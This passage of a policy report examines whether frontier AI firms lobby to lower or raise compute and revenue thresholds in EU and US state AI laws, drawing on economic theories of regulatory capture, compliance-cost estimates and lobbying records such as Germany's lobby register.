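# Do Frontier AI Firms Lobby to Lower or to Raise AI Regulatory Thresholds?

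## What are AI thresholds, and how do they get revised?

A threshold in an AI law is a test that decides which models and companies must meet the law's requirements. Few legislators want to regulate everyone who trains a neural network, so they use a measurable test, usually the amount of computation used to train a model or the annual revenue of the company that trained it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted tests of this kind for the most capable AI models. Developers below the threshold may have no duties under the law, while those above it may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents to a public agency and, in one state, pay for an outside audit.

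The firms that build the leading models (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a few others) therefore have reason to lobby over where a threshold is set, and they do. Observers disagree about whether these firms want thresholds lowered or raised. According to the regulatory-moat argument, leading firms favour low thresholds and heavy duties because these cost newcomers more than they cost established companies. According to the burden-avoidance argument, firms that a threshold covers, or soon will, try to get it raised or narrowed.

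### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a modern AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by doing arithmetic on a very large body of text, images or other data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps, and a compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a particular total. FLOP is easily confused with floating-point operations per second, which measure how fast a computer runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this mistake.

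The legal thresholds are powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of published models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's main threshold and a fifth of the threshold in the American state laws. Its estimate for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both.

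Compute thresholds treat compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests. The link is real but loose. When Epoch estimated training compute from test scores for models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The alternative is to define dangerous capabilities directly, which requires an agreed test and a finished model to run it on.

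California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state agency to judge any future definition by whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan their compute use in advance, but worse on the third because many companies do not disclose their totals. The European Commission reasoned similarly about its lower threshold. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission preferred a single figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities.

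A count of operations doesn't measure the size of the company, so some legislators add an entity test, a threshold based on the company's size, usually its annual revenue. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law.

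### The thresholds on the books

The EU's AI Act has a special regime for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which it calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Two thresholds matter in this regime. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is roughly where a model begins to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates it with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. This threshold is only indicative, so a speech-transcription model above it can fall outside the regime, and a versatile model below it can fall inside.

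The Act itself sets the upper threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page has the current wording. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite exceeding the threshold, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

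The American states set their compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. In California, every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same tests in the Illinois law.

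| Threshold | Training compute | Entity test | Standing in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, indicative GPAI line | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | None | Non-binding guidelines, published July 2025 | European Commission |
| EU, systemic-risk presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
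| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

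The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment did not change the 10^25 threshold.

### Why a fixed number catches more models each year

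Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believes are below that level but cannot rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is surely higher. Of the 33, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

Epoch AI dates the first model above the higher threshold of 10^26 to February 2025. Extrapolating current trends, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, growth of nearly 90 per cent a year. After Illinois acted in 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number at "only a handful" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection, so either the projection was too high or the handful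 includes only models whose size outsiders can establish. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A fixed compute threshold captures more models over time because leading developers spend more on training each year and newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money. The frontier moves past any fixed number, and the firms behind it cross that number later. Epoch's 33 models already include some from the French company Mistral, the start-up Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. All of these are at or just above 10^25 except Mistral Large 2, which Epoch estimates used about as much training compute as GPT-4. When GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world, only models at the top of the field reached 10^25. Many followers now reach it too, and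 each one weakens the presumption that a model above the threshold matches the most advanced models.

So a law's coverage grows even if the government leaves its threshold unchanged. A firm that asks the EU to keep its threshold at 10^25 is in effect accepting broader coverage every year, whether or not it means to. A revenue test slows this growth. For example, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that crosses 10^26 in 2028 would have to publish transparency reports under California's law, but not the full risk framework.

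### What a revision can change

Regulators can narrow a law by raising its threshold, as the Commission has already done. Its draft guidelines set the indicative threshold for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models at 10^22 FLOP, and the final version raised it to 10^23. The law firm Freshfields noted that fewer models qualify as a result. The news site The Stack reported at the time that Epoch had found at least 201 models above the higher threshold, and possibly another 126.

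Changing what developers must count can have much the same effect as changing the threshold, and disputes over it attract less notice. In California the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Under the EU guidelines, as summarized by EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers must include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data they discard, but may leave out failed experiments, evaluation runs and the training of auxiliary models. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main run and 3 × 10^24 on synthetic data, its total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the Commission exempted synthetic data, the same model would total 0.8 × 10^25 and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the threshold had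 not changed.

Counting rules also determine who is responsible for a modified model. In the EU, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Legislators can also replace the metric, usually with capability. The EU already uses a hybrid in which high-impact capability is the legal test and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Moving fully to capability could help or hurt a given firm, because the rules would then cover high-performing models trained with little compute and exempt large but mediocre ones.

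Revisions to an entity test can change what it measures as well as the dollar amount. An early print of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate site, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $5 million on computing for at least one frontier model and over $100 million across all of them. The final law instead uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up with heavy computing spending but little revenue would meet the old test but not the new one.

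Exemptions exclude a class of developers or models regardless of size. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research. The EU exempts providers of open-source models, which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, from some documentation duties if they do not charge for the model. An open-source model that crosses the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold loses this exemption, and its provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

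All five of these are scope changes, meaning they alter who or what the law covers. Making the duties lighter or heavier is a separate matter. The three state laws show the difference, because they use the same compute and revenue tests but impose different duties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours, a difference that the law firm Wiley stresses in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, which the other two do not. A firm that lobbied Illinois to drop the audit would be asking for a lighter burden, but the law would still cover it. The distinction is slightly less clear for the revenue threshold. Raising it from $500 million to $1 billion would free the companies in between from the framework but not from the transparency report. That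 is still a scope change, because the threshold moves while the duties above and below it stay the same.

### Who can revise a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure on its own initiative by a delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without a new bill. Parliament and the member states' Council can object. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to keep the figure current but wide discretion over when to act. The grounds listed in the article are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Lobbyists can argue for raising the figure because cheaper hardware brings ordinary models over the line, or for lowering it because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. As of December 2026, the Commission does not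 appear to have used this power on the 10^25 figure.

The European Commission can also revise or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which contain the 10^23 line and the accounting rules, after inviting comment from interested parties. It can also use a delegated act to amend the criteria for designating individual models, a power set out on its *Article 52* page. Officials therefore control much of the scope of the EU's rules, and a firm that wants it changed has to persuade them before it needs to approach legislators.

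In the American states, elected politicians still decide the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must take into account the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. It can only recommend changes, and a new threshold requires a new statute. New York's oversight office, inside the Department of Financial Services, will report yearly from 2028 on any updates it thinks the law needs. It can also issue regulations, though Wiley's example is extra reporting and publication requirements, which are duties rather than thresholds. The version of the Illinois bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar annual report from 2029.

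Legislatures can revise statutes quickly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that introduced the current tests. The amendment changed the whole scope of the law before any company had to comply with it.

A president can set a federal threshold by executive order, and a successor can revoke it with a signature. According to CSIS, the high compute thresholds in the state bills were modeled on Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An agency can also write a threshold into a regulation. The Commerce Department set one at 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

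A CSIS survey running to June 2026 found no federal framework for frontier models in place. The White House wanted Congress to pass a light national law that would preempt, or displace, the states' own rules, and an executive order in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. Preemption could end the state thresholds without anyone revising them. Even without preemption, a federal definition would matter in California, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of the state's law allow.

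## Why would a leading AI firm want a threshold low, and why would it want it high?

A threshold imposes costs on a leading AI firm and its competitors, and the two claims about lobbying differ over which costs matter more to the firm. Economists studied the effect on competitors decades before the first AI law. Most of the reasoning behind the regulatory-moat argument comes from three of their papers.

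### The regulatory-moat argument

The argument starts from the premise that companies often want regulation. The classic statement of this idea is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to prefer control over entry to cash from the state, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains for the firms already in the market. When Stigler wrote, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

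Stigler's account of trucks and railways comes closest to the dispute over compute thresholds. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were too long for trucks to compete well, and where the roads were good. A weight limit is a technical number with a legitimate purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but the railways also had an interest in where it was set. The limits did not apply to trains, whereas a compute threshold applies to the leading AI firm as well as its competitors, so the firm needs some further reason to want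 it low.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from something that raises its own costs too. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors, each too small to influence the price. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. The fringe produces less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge at its old output rises by more than its own average cost. In their model the price rise works out as follows:

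price rise = rise in the fringe's marginal cost × (s × f) ÷ (s × f + d)

s is the fringe's share of the market, f is the percentage by which the fringe expands output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If s is 0.4, f is 1 and d is 0.6 (invented values), the price rises by 0.4 of the fringe's extra cost, so a rule that adds €10 a unit to the fringe's costs raises the price by €4. The dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than €4 a unit to its own costs. No competitor has to leave the market, and the dominant firm doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman named product standards and other government regulations as one way to raise rivals' costs. They noted that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

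A company that openly asked for such a rule would look greedy. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how companies avoid this. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government, he had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses Sunday closing laws as its example. Baptists campaign to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers favour the same law because it shuts down their competition. The Baptists supply the public reason, and officials are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought regulators liked simple, uniform rules because they are cheap to enforce and sound fair, and a single FLOP figure is such a rule.

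The free-market R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves the leading firms as the bootleggers. A commentary on its site argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, producing "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Stigler to large technology companies, capture is more likely where innovation is fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

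Under Yandle's theory, a firm that sincerely fears its own technology and a firm that wants to handicap a competitor may ask for the same threshold. A request for a low threshold is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

The argument that regulation protects leading firms from competitors is strongest for licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress in 2023. A regulator that must approve each model can block a new entrant, and according to *Certified Safe* (2024), smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive approval process. None of the thresholds now in force in Europe or enacted in the American states triggers a licensing requirement. They trigger other duties, and whether those keep competitors out depends on how much they cost to meet.

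### What compliance costs a firm that can pay for the training run

The Future Society, a think tank, estimated the cost of compliance for large models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The estimates cover the obligations in the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, the heaviest version then under negotiation, not those in the final law. The think tank assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that this work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. It then added the cost of an outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The totals below are sums of these components.

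| Training compute | Investment needed to build the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost of compliance by only about 70 per cent. Compliance is therefore close to a fixed cost, and its share of investment is about 19 times higher for the smallest model in the table than for the largest. The moat argument is correct on this point, but even the highest share is only 1.34 per cent.

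The percentages are probably too low because The Future Society, which favours stricter rules, counted the full price of buying the chips, reasoning that cloud companies often could not rent out large enough clusters. A developer that rents its chips, or uses them for several models, spends far less on each model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million. If a euro is treated as a dollar, compliance comes to 2.5 per cent of that. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts a 10^26 run at about $100 million, so the share is 1.4 per cent. The European Commission estimates that a 10^25 run costs tens of millions of euros, so compliance would add roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

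The Future Society also assumed that every affected company already had a team testing its models for dangerous behaviour, and counted only the extra staff. An entrant without such a team would have to hire one. The leaders may pay even less than the table shows, because the state bills that became law are the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, as CSIS found. So the gap between leader and entrant is wider than The Future Society's figures imply, although both costs are small compared with the cost of the model.

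Some published estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one that the EU Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These estimates cover AI systems in general, many of which cost far less to build than a frontier model. A cost of €400,000 would be under 0.2 per cent of the cost of The Future Society's €234 million model.

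American figures for a reporting duty are lower still. The Commerce Department once proposed quarterly reports from companies whose models or computing clusters exceeded technical thresholds, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Will Rinehart (2025) calculated that this was 333 hours each. Three trade associations told the department that its total was significantly too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. That is poor evidence, but even 1,140 hours would cost only about $169,000 at $148 an hour, the rate he quotes for cybersecurity consultants.

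Salop and Scheffman's theory also fits less well because the cost is fixed. A fixed cost doesn't change what a competitor pays to serve one more customer, so a competitor that stays in the market has no reason to produce less, and the price doesn't rise. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps the leader mainly by keeping competitors out, but a company that has raised the money for a 10^25 FLOP training run will seldom abandon it because the cost rises by a few per cent.

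A new entrant faces larger obstacles anyway. Jack Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) identifies four chokepoints that favour incumbents: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a trend that would take the cost of a single run past a billion dollars by 2027.

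The moat premise becomes more plausible if a threshold stays unchanged for years. A 10^25 run gets cheaper as chips improve, but the salaries of the people who evaluate the model do not fall. If such a run cost €5 million, a compliance bill of €1 million would add a fifth to the cost, which might well decide whether a small company trained the model. An old threshold could therefore protect leaders against companies several years behind them, but it would do little against another company at the frontier, which is usually the competitor a leader worries about most.

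### The burden-avoidance argument

The burden-avoidance argument has a simpler premise, that firms would rather not have to comply. Low compliance costs weaken this argument too. A company that invests €2 billion in a model has little reason to use its political influence to avoid €1.4 million in compliance costs. If leading firms do lobby for higher thresholds, they must be worried about something other than these costs.

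Several burdens could plausibly explain why a firm would want to stay out of scope, and The Future Society did not estimate the cost of any of them. An evaluation that a firm must finish before release can delay a product. A published safety framework gives regulators and opposing lawyers a text to hold the company to, and incident reports tell officials about failures the firm might have kept private. Legislators can also attach new duties to a threshold already in use, as Illinois did with its audit. A firm that stays out of scope avoids later duties as well as present ones, so it may care about a threshold even when the current duties cost little.

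The leading firms also tend to have more models affected by where the threshold is set. A company that sells a large flagship alongside smaller, cheaper versions may have several models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while a follower has one.

Stigler himself gave a reason to doubt that leading firms would get the protection from competitors they wanted. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government distributed oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. The revenue tests in the state AI laws similarly favour small companies. A leading firm that lobbied for heavy duties to burden start-ups could find that the duties applied only to itself and its largest competitors.

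Outside experts seem to expect firms to seek weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and lobbying to raise compute thresholds in the EU came up as an example. The interviews are evidence of what informed people worried about in early 2024, but they don't measure what firms asked for.

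*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because companies might capture it. Yet it concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and says large technology firms have preferred to exploit existing rules.

General evidence of "capture" cannot show which of the two arguments is right. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases in 100 articles that fit known patterns of corporate capture. It defines capture as a process by which public bodies come to act in the interest of corporations, which covers both weakened rules and rules that keep out competitors.

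### When a lower threshold pays

Both arguments fit into one condition. A firm gains from a lower threshold only if

rivals newly covered × its gain per rival > its own models newly covered × its cost per model

If the threshold rises, the firm saves the cost of complying for each of its models that drops out of scope, but it loses whatever it gained from the burden on rivals whose models also drop out.

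Suppose a government considers raising its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in a market of seven invented companies. Firm A has a flagship far above both thresholds and four smaller models between them. Firm B and four other companies each have a single model, which falls between the thresholds. Firm C has no model above 10^25. All the figures in the table are illustrative. The cost per model loosely follows The Future Society's estimate, doubled for companies that have no testing team yet, and the gains per rival are guesses.

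| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its models | One at 3 × 10^26, four between 10^25 and 10^26 | One at 4 × 10^25 | Largest at 3 × 10^24 |
| Own models that leave scope | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost per covered model | €1 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| **Saving from the higher threshold** | **€4 million** | **€2 million** | **€0** |
| Rivals that leave scope | 5 | 4 | 5 |
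| Gain per covered rival | €0.3 million | €0.1 million | €0.05 million |
| **Advantage lost** | **€1.5 million** | **€0.4 million** | **€0.25 million** |
| Threshold it prefers | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Firm B counts only four rivals because Firm A is still covered through its flagship. On these figures, the market leader wants the threshold raised, and only the company with no model in scope wants it kept low.

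Firm A's preference could easily reverse. Both thresholds cover its flagship, so if A sold only that model, it would save nothing from a higher threshold, and the smallest gain from its rivals' burden would make it prefer 10^25. Its preference also depends heavily on whether the duties apply to the company or to each model. In California, the risk framework applies to the company and the transparency report to the model. If a single framework covered A's whole range and each extra model cost only €0.2 million, A would save €0.8 million from the higher threshold but lose €1.5 million, so it would want the threshold low.

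Outsiders cannot easily observe how much a firm gains per rival. Firm A breaks even at €0.8 million per rival. Suppose that compliance gives each covered rival a 5 per cent chance of abandoning its model, and that each departure is worth €20 million to A. The expected gain is then €1 million per rival, or €5 million in total, which exceeds the €4 million that A would save. Compliance can therefore give A a competitive advantage even when average costs are small, if it has a modest chance of driving out a valuable competitor. However, the estimates above give little reason to think that compliance costs produce even a 5 per cent chance among companies that can afford a 10^25 run.

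Firm C's preference would change once it expected to release a model at 3 × 10^25, because a threshold of 10^25 would then cost it €2 million. It would then side with A and B. Yandle described a similar reversal in older industries, where technological change left companies "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them". The Bell telephone company, for instance, had a protected market but could not enter newer, eventually more profitable fields that its own inventions had helped to create. A firm's preference in one year therefore does not reliably predict what it will want a few models later.

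### The threshold as a technical mistake

A firm may also ask for a change because the threshold no longer covers only the models legislators had in mind. The EU's 10^25 threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, so once ordinary models exceed it, a company can argue for a higher one even if it doesn't want to escape the law.

Regulators and their advisers share some of these doubts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission regards training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, and may change its approach. That remark concerns the guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, not the 10^25 figure. Studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, examine estimates of training compute based on the hardware used and on the model's parameters, and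 find that complex model designs are hard to estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, though it says compute may still be the best cost-based measure. It is more critical of tests based on company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model.

DeepSeek shows why the technical argument cannot only favour higher thresholds. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it or add another test. A firm that wants thresholds to be accurate should therefore also accept a test that covers capable models trained with little compute.

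Lawmakers and researchers have already drafted such triggers. As of October 2025, New York's RAISE bill also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes covering models whose later fine-tuning uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. Fine-tuning at that scale would cost over $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, so the rule would spare individuals and small organisations.

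A firm's view of a low-compute trigger indicates its motive only when considered with its view of the compute threshold. A firm that wants regulation to hold back rivals may welcome the trigger because it covers low-cost competitors, but will oppose a higher threshold. A firm that wants to avoid regulation itself will ask for a higher threshold and oppose the trigger, which could cover its own distilled models. Only a firm concerned with accuracy has reason to support both the trigger and a higher threshold.

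A leader that supports a revenue test exempting start-ups is acting against any interest it has in a moat. But the exemption doesn't change the leader's own obligations if its revenue is above the cutoff, so its support is little evidence of whether it wants to avoid the burden itself. The table below applies the three explanations to a leading firm with revenue over $500 million, a flagship model above 10^26 FLOP and several smaller models below that threshold.

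| Change | Regulatory moat | Burden avoidance | Technical update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | Keep it low enough to cover the companies close behind | Raise it above as many of the firm's own models as possible | Raise it as the frontier moves, and lower it if better methods make smaller models equally capable |
| What counts towards it | Count the methods that competitors rely on, such as distillation | Leave out synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work the firm does itself | Count whatever adds to capability |
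| The metric | Accept a capability test if it catches cheap competitors | Favour whichever metric leaves out the firm's own models | Add a capability test that also catches models trained with little compute |
| The entity test | Oppose it, or set it low enough to include start-ups | Raise it above the firm's own revenue, and otherwise show little interest | Oppose it as the sole test, since small companies can build capable models |
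| Exemptions | Oppose exemptions for start-ups and open-source competitors | Seek exemptions that fit the firm's own models | Exempt only models that lack the relevant capabilities, whoever makes them |
| The weight of duties | Heavy, with large fixed costs such as licences and audits | Light | No prediction |

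## What record of firms' positions exists, and how far can it be trusted?

Checking those predictions requires a record of what firms asked for and when. No single archive holds one. Some requests are in signed public documents, some are in government files, and some were never written down.

### Where firms state their positions

Consultation responses are usually the best evidence. When the European Commission or an American agency invites comments on a draft, companies and trade associations reply in writing, under their own names and often clause by clause. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) publicised its reply on the EU's general-purpose AI guidelines in May 2025, two months before the Commission settled the final text.

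American agencies post most of the comments they receive on a public website. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations and analysed the 2,664 that were long enough to have real content. The agencies had not published 146 of the comments, so the researchers requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

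Firms also write to legislative committees and governors. They can ask a committee for amendments, but once a bill has passed, they mostly ask the governor to sign or veto it, and their letters may not mention the threshold. Associations often publish lists of their own letters. The AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page, from a coalition that favours open AI development, lists comments to two federal agencies and a statement against SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The page includes only what the coalition chose to publish.

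American lobbying disclosures help much less. Companies must report how much they spent and which subjects their lobbyists covered, but not what they asked for. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI issues in 2023, with 81, followed by the software company Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. These figures measure effort, but they don't show whether the lobbyists sought a higher threshold, a lower one, or something unrelated such as copyright.

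Journalists, researchers and campaign groups have obtained further documents through leaks and information requests. The AI Accountability Lab cites files that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, used to trace how technology companies pressed for weaker safety duties in the AI Act. Private documents are valuable because their writers did not expect the public to read them. But they are incomplete, because they cover only the officials and months that somebody asked about.

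### How an unsigned paper gets an author

Germany's lobby register makes public some written lobbying that would otherwise stay private. Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bericht der registerführenden Stelle nach § 9 Absatz 1 des Lobbyregistergesetzes* that registration has been compulsory since January 2022, and that since March 2024 lobbyists have also had to disclose much of the content of their lobbying. They must upload "fundamental" papers, meaning those with their main arguments or positions on a particular law. This includes EU laws when a company lobbies the German government about them.

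One of the uploaded files, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is a three-page paper in English with no company name, author or date. Germany's lobby register law requires lobbyists to upload papers in anonymised form (Deutscher Bundestag, *Konsolidierte Fassung des seit dem 1. März 2024 geltenden Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)*, 2024), so these omissions are not a sign of concealment.

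The paper is unsigned, and Microsoft's name comes from its register entry. Under the Lobbyregister heading *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), Microsoft Deutschland GmbH lists nine papers on the AI Act, each with a date and a recipient. One is a three-page document numbered SG2506230035, which the company sent to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 23 June 2025. The entry links to the unsigned paper, whose file has the same number. The text fits the date, because it treats 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, as still to come.

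Microsoft's German subsidiary declared the paper as its own submission, though the parent company or a consultant may have drafted it. The Bundestag's staff do not verify each entry, but they can demand evidence when one looks wrong, and breaking the disclosure rules can lead to a fine. A company has little reason to claim a lobbying paper it never sent, so the attribution is probably reliable.

The register publishes papers more slowly than a consultation website. The law sets the end of the quarter as the deadline for uploads, but the company's entry, the Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025) page, did not change between 8 April and 24 September 2025, and the June paper appears in Lobbyregister (2025) data from 24 September. Outsiders could therefore read it only about three months after the ministry received it, when the Commission had already published its final guidelines.

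The register also omits a good deal. Allianz Rechtssicherheit's *Handreichung Lobbyregister 2024* (2024), a guide for non-profit groups, explains that the law does not cover answers to an official's direct request for information or contacts with ministry staff below the head of a unit. LobbyControl, a German transparency group, welcomed the 2024 reform but objected to the remaining blanket exemptions. It also wanted a "footprint" for each law, showing which lobbyists had tried to influence it.

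### What existing studies have counted

Several groups have tried to organise this material. For the AI Accountability Lab study, Abeba Birhane and six co-authors sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and research funding. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles in their own discussions, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit.

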